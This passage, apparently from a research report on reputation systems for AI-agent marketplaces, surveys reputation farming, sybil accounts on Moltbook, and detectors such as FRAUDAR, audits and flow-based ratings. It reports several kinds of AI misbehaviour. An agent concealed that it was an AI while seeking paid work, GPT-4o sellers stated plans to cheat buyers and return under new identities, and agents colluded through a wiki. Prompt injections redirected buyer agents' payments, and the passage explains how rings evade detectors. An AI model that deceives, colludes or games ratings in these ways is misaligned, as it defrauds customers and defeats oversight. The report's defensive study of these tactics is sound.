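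If the complainers were sock puppets, the deception that won Jia Tan control took place in emails, outside the code history. Signed emails would have proved only that someone held the complainers' keys. The case otherwise resembles the agent that does two hundred small jobs well in order to steal from a large one, but it is harder to prevent. The usual remedy is to limit each new job to the value of past work, which is difficult to apply here because nobody had assigned a value to control of XZ Utils, and a maintainer who wants to retire eventually has to hand over all of it.

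### Credit for other people's work

Three months later, Pursell (2024) issued a warning for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*. Maintainers had noticed strangers approving or commenting on pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that the projects had closed long ago. The approvals had no effect on the code, but they appeared on the strangers' profiles as activity in well-known projects.

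Pursell classed the reputation farming as confirmed but said it was unknown whether it had been used in attacks. He advised maintainers to report such accounts and lock old discussions. In a reply under the same title on a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2024) disliked the advice about locking because late follow-ups are sometimes useful.

In his reply, he also passed on a cleverer trick. The Linux kernel project does not accept pull requests through GitHub, which only hosts a copy of its code. On March 31, 2024, a developer emailed a change to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. About two hours later, an unrelated person opened a pull request on GitHub for the same commit. When Torvalds accepted the original and the GitHub copy updated, GitHub found a commit with the same hash and marked the stranger's request as merged.

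The hash and the history of the code were both correct, but GitHub's software wrongly treated a matching hash as evidence of who had proposed the change. A log of agents' jobs could have the same flaw if it credited whoever first submitted the hash of a finished translation.

AI has since made real contributions easy enough to farm. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes a contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018 and then sent his project three pull requests within a short time. In all three, Anthropic's Claude had corrected spelling and grammar in comments, which don't affect how a program runs. The changes were harmless and correct, but Neil closed all three pull requests because he believed the contributor only wanted the credit.

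He concedes that this may have been unreasonable, and he had no direct evidence of the motive. His account still illustrates how reputation farming can hurt honest newcomers. Maintainers who can no longer tell interest from self-promotion may turn away small first contributions, which are how many programmers start. Neil's project has also become more selective about publishing reports of minor security flaws, since these too bring public credit to whoever submits them.

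### Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests

In February 2026, an AI agent did this on a larger scale. Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, an article for the security company Socket, reports that an account named Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories within two weeks of joining GitHub. Maintainers merged several, including some in Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, two widely used programming tools.

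The account opened about seven pull requests a day, but few maintainers could have noticed the pace. Its 103 requests were spread over 95 repositories, so at least 87 repositories received a single request from a new contributor. Their maintainers could see the pattern only by looking at the account's whole history.

The account then used the merged changes as credentials. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the account emailed Nolan Lawson, who works for Socket and maintains the database program PouchDB. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent with "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a popular program for running such agents. Apostol, in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, adds that it offered paid consulting and accepted cryptocurrency. Its GitHub profile and commercial website did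 not mention that it was an AI.

None of these reports mentions malicious code. Apostol writes that the changes met the standards of human reviewers and that the agent discussed technical details with them. An honest freelancer also does good work, lists it and asks for paid work. The clearest fault in the reported conduct is that most maintainers did not know they were dealing with an AI.

The comparison with XZ Utils comes from Socket, which argued that agents able to submit so many pull requests could help set up attacks on important software. Socket sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in the warning, but its reasoning is sound, if incomplete. An agent can collect accepted changes much faster than Jia Tan did, but a merged correction gives its author no control over a project. Jia Tan needed more than a year of work to get that control, and probably also the pressure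 from the complainers. Nobody has reported that Kai Gritun asked for it.

How much the agent did by itself is also uncertain. Apostol says that it acted without human intervention, but the cited evidence is weak. The email passed the standard checks on its sending domain, which establish who was allowed to send from that address, and its header named a Mac mini, a small home computer. Both facts are equally consistent with an autonomous agent and with a person at that computer telling the agent what to do.

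### How many people were behind Moltbook?

A single account can farm a reputation by doing real work, but a collusion ring needs many accounts. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the usual example of how easily one person can create them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a ratio of 88 agents per human on the site. That figure comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the cloud-security company Wiz describes how its researchers found the site's database open to anyone in January 2026. The site did not limit registrations, so a simple program could register millions of agents.

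One of those programs belonged to Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that he had directed his AI agent to register a million accounts. She does not say whether these were among the 1.5 million agents that Wiz counted in its ratio. If they were, the remaining half million would average about 29 per owner.

Even that figure may be a ratio of counts from two different groups. An agent could register with a single request, and a human was supposed to verify it afterwards by email and a post on X. Many agents apparently never reached the second step. By late April 2026, the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which humans had verified only about 205,000, or 7%.

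A verified agent's profile shows the X account that claimed it. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports such an account for 97% of 181,946 agents. But several agents may share an owner. According to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), one human account could at first control hundreds of agents.

One person can control several X accounts, because these are also easy to create. Li examined 18,651 X accounts that owned agents and classified the 30.9% with no followers as disposable accounts created for Moltbook. Some surely were, but a person who joined X just to verify one agent would also have no followers. The number of principals could therefore be close to the number of X accounts or far below it.

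The accounts' behavior is better evidence of coordination. Li found that four accounts had written 32.4% of the 405,707 comments in his early data, almost all on February 5. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although he also found that their texts varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which could point to several operators. Either way, independent agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together.

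These accounts flooded the site with comments, but there is no evidence that they rated each other highly. Moltbook has a vote-based score called karma, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and found no reward or other practical reason for agents to take part. The site is therefore strong evidence that identities were easy to create, but we can learn little from it about what agents do when good ratings bring in money.

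Moltbook was not an authenticated log. Wiz's researchers could edit existing posts without logging in. Signatures and hash chains would have made such edits detectable, but they would not have stopped the million registrations, since each account could have had its own valid key.

### Buyers facing invented credentials

Controlled experiments can provide the incentives that Moltbook lacked. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from Microsoft built a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and searches for businesses. It then exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one. The main markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran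 each experiment five times.

To test how easily the buyers could be deceived, the researchers gave one business various dishonest descriptions. One listed invented distinctions, including a place in the Michelin Guide. Another claimed more than 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted a made-up review. Others warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants or contained prompt injections, which are texts disguised as instructions to the buyer's model. The researchers compared the average number of payments the business received, out of a possible three, with the average under an honest description.

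Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, typically sending the dishonest business less than one payment out of three, but a strongly worded prompt injection in the restaurant market raised Gemini's average to 1.6. GPT-4o and two small models with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injections often redirected all their payments. Fake credentials and fake reviews also increased the two small models' payments to the dishonest business.

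Some buyer agents trusted invented praise, but the better models of 2025 mostly did not. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but the test was also easier than detecting fabricated reviews in a log. The praise appeared in the seller's own advertisement, where a sensible buyer expects exaggeration. The market had no rating system, so no model had to decide whether to believe twenty validly signed reviews from twenty different keys. A model that ignores a restaurant's boast about its customers might still trust those reviews, because they appear to come from someone other than the restaurant.

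Bansal and colleagues also found that buyers favored the first offer, a bias that could make reputation matter less than expected. Depending on the model and market, the first of three offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third rarely won. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time in a market for building contractors. An honest competitor's longer record makes little difference to a buyer who never compares offers. To win such buyers, a reputation farmer would need to reply quickly and have enough standing to be acceptable.

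### Sellers that plan their exit

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on whether agents exploit a rating system for profit. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers in a market. In each round, sellers choose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers learn the true quality only after paying, then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that other buyers can see after a delay.

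The platform sets prices that make cheating tempting. A seller earns $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality item, $1 on an honestly advertised low-quality one, and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality, in which case the buyer loses $4.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans and checked the answers for five ways of exploiting ratings. The sellers were not instructed to use any of the five.

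| Weakness of the rating system | Sellers planning to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Cheating in the last rounds, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Returning under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Cheating before the first ratings appear | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | 23.2% |
| Cheating while recent bad ratings are still invisible | 16.2% |

The second is whitewashing. Earlier research on reputation systems uses "value imbalance" to mean selling cheap items honestly and then cheating on expensive ones, the form of reputation farming that needs no false entries. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers planned to do this, but they had little opportunity in a market with only two kinds of goods.

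These percentages measure stated plans. Questions about a weakness can draw a model's attention to it, so the rates might be lower among sellers that nobody questioned. Lei and colleagues report that some sellers did carry out such plans, by returning under new identities and selling falsely advertised goods. They ran each version of the market only five times, with one model, and treat the results as indicating the direction of effects.

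They then let sellers back their claims with a stake, which they call a warrant. A seller who advertises high quality can lock up $8. A buyer who receives something worse can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. A seller who cheats and is challenged ends up with $6 − $8 = −$2. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, cheating earns $(6 − 8q) on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once q exceeds 1/4.

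With the stake, falsely advertised sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run (roughly 13% of sales) to 14.0 (3%), even though total sales rose from 357 to about 462. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains almost doubled. The stake worked less well when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war. Sellers then made an average of 8.0 false sales with the stake and 9.8 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

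This is encouraging evidence that stakes work against sellers who cheat real customers. It does not apply to fabricated entries, because an accomplice never challenges them, so q is zero.

### Would agents fabricate entries together?

No published experiment seems to have given language-model agents an authenticated log in which they could profit by signing entries about jobs nobody did. The design of Lei and colleagues' market prevents this behavior. Sellers can only list goods and buyers can only buy and rate them, so no seller can rate itself. Where the researchers allowed messages, agents could read only those from others in the same role, so a seller could not offer a buyer money for a good rating.

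When simulations do contain rings, the researchers have usually programmed them in. In *Internet 3.0*, the researchers programmed a clique of 5 to 10 agents to call one another, which inflated the clique's importance. This setup can test a ranking formula, but it can't show whether agents would form a clique on their own. The coordinated reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries don't show this either, since a person with a script could have produced all of their ratings.

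Research on other markets makes such rings plausible. Lei and colleagues cite auction experiments from 2025 in which language-model agents colluded. Colluding bidders and colluding raters both harm outsiders for a shared gain, but bidders can collude by holding back bids, which requires no false statement, while raters must sign receipts for jobs that never happened. A model trained to be honest might therefore refuse to sign a false receipt even if it would collude in an auction.

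A direct test would let seller and buyer agents talk privately, give each a signing key, and send more business to agents with more log entries. The researchers would know which jobs had taken place, so they could count the false entries. They would also need a control in which entries bring no business, because an agent that signs whatever its partner proposes, even when neither gains by it, is careless rather than collusive, and carelessness may need a different remedy.

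## Tests of methods for detecting coordinated entries

An unalterable log also preserves any traces a colluding ring leaves. Members may rate the same few agents, submit many entries at once, repeat each other's wording or deal with nobody outside the group. Closed loops of payments and shared funders exposed wash traders, but many logs contain no payment data. Researchers have tested detectors for the other traces, sometimes on fake entries they planted and sometimes on sellers they had watched cheating.

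### Dense blocks of ratings

A principal with few fake customers has to use each of them many times. If 20 fake customers all rate the same 20 agents, they produce 400 entries among 40 identities, far more than ordinary trade would. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) searches for such dense blocks of entries, and its method also handles camouflage, in which fake customers rate honest agents to look normal.

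FRAUDAR scores a group of customers and agents by adding up the weights of all ratings within the group and dividing by the number of identities in it. If an agent has d ratings in total, each of them has a weight of

1 / ln(d + 5),

so ratings of popular agents count for less. Suppose three fake customers each rate three ring agents. As camouflage, they also rate P, a popular honest agent that 97 other customers have rated. The search then runs as follows:

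1. It starts with all 104 identities. The nine ratings of ring agents weigh 0.48 each and the 100 ratings of P weigh 0.21 each, which gives a score of 25.8 / 104 = 0.25.
2. It removes whichever identity contributes least. The 97 honest customers go first, one at a time, and the score climbs to 0.71.
3. P now contributes least, because only its three camouflage ratings remain. Removing it raises the score to 0.72.
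4. Removing any of the six remaining identities lowers the score to 0.58. The search continues until nobody is left, then returns the group that had the highest score, which is the three fake customers and the three ring agents.

If every rating had the same weight, the search would have flagged P too, since 12 ratings among seven identities is more per identity than nine among six.

The ring's score depends only on the ratings inside it and on how many ratings its agents have, so its members cannot lower the score by rating outsiders as camouflage. Hooi and colleagues also proved that the search always finds a group with at least half the highest possible score, which limits how much a ring can do unnoticed. In their TripAdvisor data, assuming at least half of each product's ratings are fake, 50 fake accounts promoting between 100 and 1,000 products could escape only by giving less than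 2% of the possible ratings, or under one fake rating per product. The limits were looser on Amazon data because honest groups there are also dense, which makes a ring easier to hide.

To test FRAUDAR, Hooi and colleagues added 200 fake users and 200 products to a sample of Amazon reviews. Once each fake user had reviewed about eight of the added products, FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that were correct. It did so with and without camouflage, and also when the fake reviews came from hijacked accounts of real users.

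*BadLink* (2018), which presents a rival method, reports less favorable results for FRAUDAR. All the methods compared had difficulty when each fake account wrote only five reviews. At 15 reviews with random camouflage, 18% of FRAUDAR's flags were wrong, and the method failed when camouflage made the fake accounts about as dense as honest ones. These results are compatible with the proof, because camouflage cannot lower the ring's own score but can raise the scores of groups that include honest products.

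### Products with the same reviewers

Fake entries planted for a test behave the way researchers imagine fakes do. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used better ground truth, the roughly 1,500 Amazon products from the earlier study of Facebook recruitment groups. It compared them with 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same search results.

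The study linked two products if they shared a reviewer. An ordinary product's reviewers come from a pool of millions of customers, while sellers who buy reviews draw on the relatively small pool of people in the Facebook groups, so their products share reviewers. The two most useful signals were the clustering coefficient (how often a product's neighbors are also linked to each other) and eigenvector centrality, which is high for a product that shares reviewers with other well-connected products.

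The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest.

| Evidence used | Review buyers caught | Comparison products flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Metadata (ratings, timing, review lengths) | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words in the reviews | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All combined | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Some of the flags in the last column may be correct, since a competitor could have bought reviews somewhere the researchers were not watching.

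A marketplace without known cheats to train on can still look for clusters of similar products. He et al. sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by their network features and metadata. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those that the trained classifier labeled as review buyers. This is weaker evidence than the first test because the classifier used many of the same features as the grouping, and nobody knew which products had really bought reviews.

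### Bursts in time

Recruitment campaigns also produce many reviews in a short period. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, searched public Amazon data for suspicious bursts of reviews. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts, 87 were for products that the team had independently seen in Facebook recruitment groups. The method also identified 92.2% of the reviewers known to have been recruited, but that figure does not measure how many ordinary reviewers it would flag. Regulators and other outsiders can therefore do some of this detection without Amazon's private records.

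*Reputation inflation detection in a Chinese C2C market* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2011) studied how to detect inflated reputations in a market where consumers sell to each other. Paid reviewers can avoid bursts by waiting, and the Taobao brushing websites that Xu and colleagues infiltrated scripted such delays for their workers. The workers were harder to disguise. Because a few websites served thousands of sellers, the same accounts probably bought from many unrelated shops. This pattern exposed the Amazon products, and Taobao had the records needed to look for it.

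### Repeated wording

Copied text was once an easy sign of a fake review, but a language model can write every review differently. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested 300 people in the United Kingdom on 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1, which was told to vary the length and include typing errors. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and often believed fake negative ones, which would help someone sabotaging a competitor. General-purpose language models were no more accurate and tended to accept reviews as real.

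Programs built to recognize AI text do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four such programs on texts that included Amazon reviews of about 80 words. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews and missed at most 0.5% of the AI ones. Two other commercial detectors wrongly flagged about 2%, and an older open-source one flagged 31%. These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy because the researchers set each detector's threshold on the same texts they tested it on.

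Detectors also miss more AI text when the writer tries harder to avoid detection. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. The detectors caught at least 99% of AI text written from a simple prompt, but missed 10 to 18% when the model first read five passages by a human author and imitated the style. Training the model helps it avoid detection more. In a test on reviews of scientific papers, *PeerReveal* (2026) found that the best detector missed 43% of AI reviews after such training, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human reviews.

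Detecting AI-written text does not separate honest from fabricated entries in a log of agents' jobs, because an honest agent's review of a real job is AI-written too. It would also miss the paid reviews on Amazon, which came from human customers who had really bought the product. Wording helps only if it connects entries that should be independent, for example when twenty supposed strangers make the same unusual mistake in praising a translator.

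### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 200 of a log's 10,000 entries are fabricated. A detector catches 90% of the fabricated entries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It then flags 180 fabricated entries and 490 genuine ones, so only about 27% of the flagged entries are fabricated. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the detector is quite accurate, because genuine entries outnumber fabricated ones 49 to 1.

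A rate of 2% is realistic for some markets. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the analysis flagged about 1,500 of the 65,000 home and kitchen products, or 2.3%, as likely review buyers. At 2%, given the error rates in the table, only 12% of the combined classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 9% for the network evidence alone and 14% for the words alone. He and colleagues recommend network evidence to platforms that want to avoid false positives, on the grounds that it catches the most review buyers. But false positives depend on the last column of the table, where the words did best. A stricter threshold would reduce the network classifier's false alarms but miss more buyers.

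The table probably overstates the false-alarm rate for ordinary products, because the comparison group consisted of close competitors. In the whole category, two groups that made up 3.4% of the products received about 70% of the combined classifier's flags, so it cannot have flagged more than about 5% of all products. Its false-alarm rate across the category must therefore have been well below 11.9%.

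The detector in the first example could wrongly flag no more than 0.2% of genuine entries if 90% of its flags were to be correct. A second detector with the same error rates, applied to the 670 flagged entries, would leave 162 fabricated and about 25 genuine ones, so 87% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a graph method and a timing method might both flag an honest pair that exchanges many small jobs every morning.

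False flags are much less of a problem where fabrication is common. If half the entries were fabricated, as may well be true in parts of the ERC-8004 registries, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A marketplace therefore needs to estimate how common fabrication is before it can decide how much to trust a flag.

### Rings that adapt

Groups of people who collude on reviews already study how detectors work. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) surveyed 36 brokers of paid reviews and 38 reviewers about how they operate and evade detection. AI agents reduce the effort needed to evade detection in the same ways, though some traces still take more effort to disguise than others.

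Software can easily reword entries and spread them over time, for example by submitting one every eight days for a year. The evidence on what remains detectable comes from political messaging. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted campaigns written by a language model among 1.07 million real messages from 195 Telegram channels. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the messages were reworded, staggered or sent without links. A detector that compared meanings, even across languages, still found loud campaigns but not quiet ones.

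Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote all the background messages. Every detector failed there, because the background was about 40 times more uniform in meaning than the real one. They treat this uniformity as a flaw in the simulation, but the honest background in a market of AI agents might be just as uniform. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out that coordination detectors assume legitimate users show some individuality, and a thousand independent agents running the same model may show very little.

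Partners are harder to vary. The Amazon network method works because paid reviewers are scarce, but where keys are free, a principal can use each fake customer only once. In the FRAUDAR example, nine single-use customers could supply the nine fake ratings. The group would then have 12 members instead of six, and its score would fall from 0.72 to 0.36. No two ring agents would share a customer, so the network of shared reviewers would contain no links between them.

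A marketplace can respond by giving little weight to customers without a history. The principal must then either reuse its fake customers, which makes the block denser, or build a record for each one. If each record takes ten one-dollar purchases from outsiders, building records for 400 single-use customers costs $4,000, less the value of whatever they bought.

The same distinction applies to rings whose members deal with nobody else. Fake customers can easily rate outsiders to hide their isolation, particularly in a registry that accepts ratings without a purchase, but the ring's agents have a much harder time attracting ratings from honest customers. A detector should therefore look at who rates an agent rather than whom else those customers rate. But an agent's first few real clients may also come from one small circle, so isolation is weak evidence of collusion until the agent has been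 in business for some time.

Separate firms with real customers are the most difficult case. Suppose the five translation firms from the earlier example each have 100 ratings from real customers, and every firm also gives each of the other four a false rating. FRAUDAR would count each firm twice, once as a customer and once as an agent. The group has 20 false ratings but scores 0.43, below the 0.72 of the small ring, which had nine false ratings. The discount that protected the popular agent P also protects these firms, because their real business makes them popular.

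False praise also helps such firms less if every rating counts equally, since four ratings hardly change the average of 104 ratings. It becomes valuable if members can give each other much larger endorsements, as they did with their $1,000 vouchers under maximum flow. If the influence of any single partner were capped, the ring would need more entries to gain as much, which would make it easier to detect.

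### Honest partners who look like a ring

Legitimate partners can also have frequent, regular and almost exclusive dealings, as when a translation agent and a layout agent pass all their work to each other, or a company's purchasing agent deals with its three approved suppliers. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not every coordinated pattern comes from manipulation, and cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. Errors may also fall mainly on certain groups. The detector that compared meanings on Telegram had different false alarm rates for channels with different political perspectives. In an agent market, firms in a narrow trade could be falsely flagged more often because they share clients and vocabulary.

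Mistakes in the analysis can also produce false accusations. In 2026, investigators reported that thousands of AI agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI models, had used a small German wiki to pass each other answers to research tasks. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested the wiki's edit log for coordination. He counted pairs of edits that different agents had made to the same page at around the same time, then shuffled the agents' names to see how many such pairs chance would produce. The first result looked highly significant (p ≈ 0.0005). But his program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. Shuffling could only reduce that number, so the test would have found collusion in almost any log.

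The faulty test would have flagged honest agents. After Murtuza corrected the error, edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than chance would predict, so the test missed cooperation that was obvious from the posts. A text search found messages between agents in 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of those he analyzed.

A ring can also frame a competitor. If the three fake customers in the FRAUDAR example also rate Q, an honest agent with only two other ratings, Q's ratings weigh 0.43 each. Adding Q to the ring then raises the group's score from 0.72 to 0.80, so the search flags Q too. At the median fee in the ERC-8004 registry on Base, the three fake ratings would cost less than a cent. He et al. warn that banning suspected Amazon sellers would give people a reason to buy fake reviews for their competitors. They suggest making suspected sellers less visible in search results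 instead, which could remove the profit from fake reviews and does less harm to innocent sellers.

The base-rate example supports a mild response to a flag alone. If a marketplace slashed a $19.50 stake for each of the 670 flagged entries, it would take $3,510 from fabricators and $9,555 from honest parties. Ignoring the flagged entries until someone has checked them would temporarily lower honest agents' scores, but would not directly take any money from them.

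### What random audits add

Checking only flagged entries cannot show what a detector missed. Hooi and colleagues included unflagged accounts when they tested FRAUDAR on a 2009 copy of Twitter's 41.7-million-user network. The method had flagged a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68% of all possible links existed. The researchers drew 125 accounts at random from each side and mixed them with two control groups of 100 unflagged accounts each. The people judging the accounts did not know which group each one came from.

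Among the accounts FRAUDAR flagged, 57% of the followers and 40% of the accounts they followed were classed as fraudulent, deleted or suspended. The same was true of 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% of unflagged accounts chosen at random. FRAUDAR had therefore found a suspicious group, though many of its members met none of these criteria.

The last control group also shows how much the method missed. If 12% of all users had these signs, that would be about five million accounts, compared with 8,344 in the flagged block. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, and some of the deleted accounts were surely innocent. Even so, searching for the single densest block clearly cannot measure how common fraud is.

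A random audit of a job log could provide the missing base rate. If auditors checked 400 randomly chosen entries and found eight fabricated, they could estimate the rate at 2%, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4%. The marketplace could also use the confirmed cases as ground truth to test its detectors. Jabarian and Imas call for routine public audits of AI-text detectors, similar to stress tests for banks, because they expect the detectors and the methods of evading them to keep changing.

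Random selection also deters rings that leave no visible trace, because varying the wording and timing of entries does not make them less likely to be chosen. If auditors check 1% of entries, they have a 98.5% chance of checking at least one from a ring that fabricated 420. For a pair that fabricated 20, the chance is 18%.

An auditor can expose an invented job by asking for the source text, the payment and the client's account of what it needed, but may find nothing wrong with a staged job that the ring really did. If auditors recognize one staged entry in five, the larger ring's chance of exposure falls to 57%. Once they confirm a staged entry, they can use the graph to choose which partners to check next.

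## Simulated attacks on rating systems for AI agents

Detectors and audits are used to find fabricated entries in a log. A rating system can also leave those entries in place and limit their effect on ratings. Maximum flow, for example, counts only trust that starts from a customer's own past trades. Researchers have tested several such designs by adding simulated attackers to real trading records.

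### A limit on fraud, tested with eBay sales

Two of the newer systems for agents are based on the model in *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011). *Bazaar* describes an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, fabricated positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

Bazaar links two users when a trade between them succeeds, and the link's capacity is the total value of their successful trades. Before a purchase, Bazaar checks whether the maximum flow between buyer and seller covers the price. If it does, Bazaar reserves capacity equal to the price until the buyer gives feedback. In one example, buyer A pays seller D $10, and Bazaar reserves $2 on a path through B and $8 on a path through C. If A is satisfied, Bazaar releases both amounts and adds a $10 link between A and D. If A complains, Bazaar permanently removes the reserved $10 of capacity. If A gives neutral feedback,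 or none before a deadline, Bazaar releases the capacity and adds no link.

Each theft that a buyer reports therefore uses up links between the thief and honest users. Across all their identities, a thief can steal no more than the total value of those identities' past successful trades with honest users. The reservation also prevents a trick common on eBay, where a seller took many payments at once before the first complaint appeared.

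The researchers tested Bazaar on 8.9 million pieces of feedback on purchases and sales by 3.2 million British eBay users over 90 days. They built the network from a random 80% of the feedback and replayed the rest, using only people with at least five trades. Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1.1% (clothing) and 4.7% (electronics) of good sales, depending on the category. When the researchers made 1% of users malicious, none could steal more than the limit.

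In a separate calculation, Post and colleagues compared the value of each seller's negatively and positively rated sales, and counted any excess of negative over positive as sales that Bazaar would have flagged. The total was about £165,000, or 36% of negatively rated sales. The estimate is rough because it ignores the order of the sales and any trust a seller had earned before the 90 days. Some complaints may also have been about parcels lost in the mail.

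If the error rates held for every purchase in the data, Bazaar would have wrongly flagged about 187,000 good sales, worth roughly £3 million at average prices. A marketplace that blocked all flagged sales would stop much more honest business than fraud. Post and colleagues also suggest requiring escrow or insurance for flagged sales, which seems the better use of the method.

### References from fellow customers

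Ramji and colleagues built Anduin to help an agent choose among hundreds of unfamiliar providers, which a yes-or-no check doesn't do. Anduin ranks providers by their payment history. The data cover 66,073,201 x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, that 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 providers between March 23 and August 26, 2026.

Suppose a buyer already pays provider P, and other customers of P also pay provider N, which the buyer has never used. Anduin treats these customers' payments as references for N and can combine them in three ways. For example, suppose the buyer has paid P $4, one other customer has paid P and N $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each.

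- The flow rating is the maximum flow from the buyer to N. All trust has to pass through the buyer's $4 link with P, so N scores 4.
- The sum rating gives each fellow customer a separate copy of the buyer's $4. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, so N scores 5.
- The amplified rating pools the copies. Two fellow customers make $8 available, and the first can carry all of it, so N scores 8.

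An attacker may also want to promote its own provider, called N here. Ramji and colleagues assume that the buyer's current providers are honest and that no honest customer has paid N. Every path from the buyer to N then runs through a fellow customer that the attacker controls. Such a customer carries no more trust than it has paid to the buyer's current providers, and the attacker cannot recover that money. These payments form a cut between the buyer and N, so if the attacker's identities have paid those providers m dollars in total, N cannot score more than m. Payments among the attacker's identities lie beyond the cut, and copying the buyer's capacity does not raise this limit, so it holds for all three ratings.

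This limit applies to each buyer separately. If P has a thousand customers, $10 spent at P can raise N's rating by up to $10 with each of them. Unlike Bazaar, Anduin does not reserve trust, so it does not limit the customers' combined losses.

### Accuracy against attack cost

To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers paid a new provider that already had at least two customers, and these 813 had an average of 381 candidates each. They had spent $41,331 in total. The researchers then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank with all 813.

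| Rating | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |

Counting fellow customers is a simple form of collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought" lists. It is about as accurate as the amplified rating but 23 times cheaper to attack, because a fellow customer who has spent a cent counts as much as one who has spent $100. The flow rating is hard to attack but not very useful. It can't exceed what the buyer has spent, so several providers can tie at that maximum, as happened for 78% of buyers.

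First place is most expensive in the overall usage ranking because overtaking the leading provider would take 12.8 million payments, at an assumed fee of $0.017 each. But the leader's payment count is exceptional, and a top-ten place in this ranking costs less than under any of Anduin's ratings. The paper defines the ranking by the number of distinct buyers, but 12.8 million is far more than the number of buyers, so the cost must be based on a count of payments. In a ranking by distinct buyers, first place would cost at most about $2,300.

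The three self-paying wallets that Ling and colleagues found made about 27 million payments in a month, so even 12.8 million would not be unprecedented. If a facilitator covers the fees, the attacker pays almost nothing.

This also weakens the figures for Anduin's own ratings. The ratings add the $0.017 fee to the weight of every payment, assuming that the buyer pays it. If the facilitator pays it instead, an attacker who makes a thousand purchases at a tenth of a cent each gets $18 of weight for $1. Weighting payments by price alone would prevent this, and the amplified rating would still put the right provider first for 22.5% of buyers.

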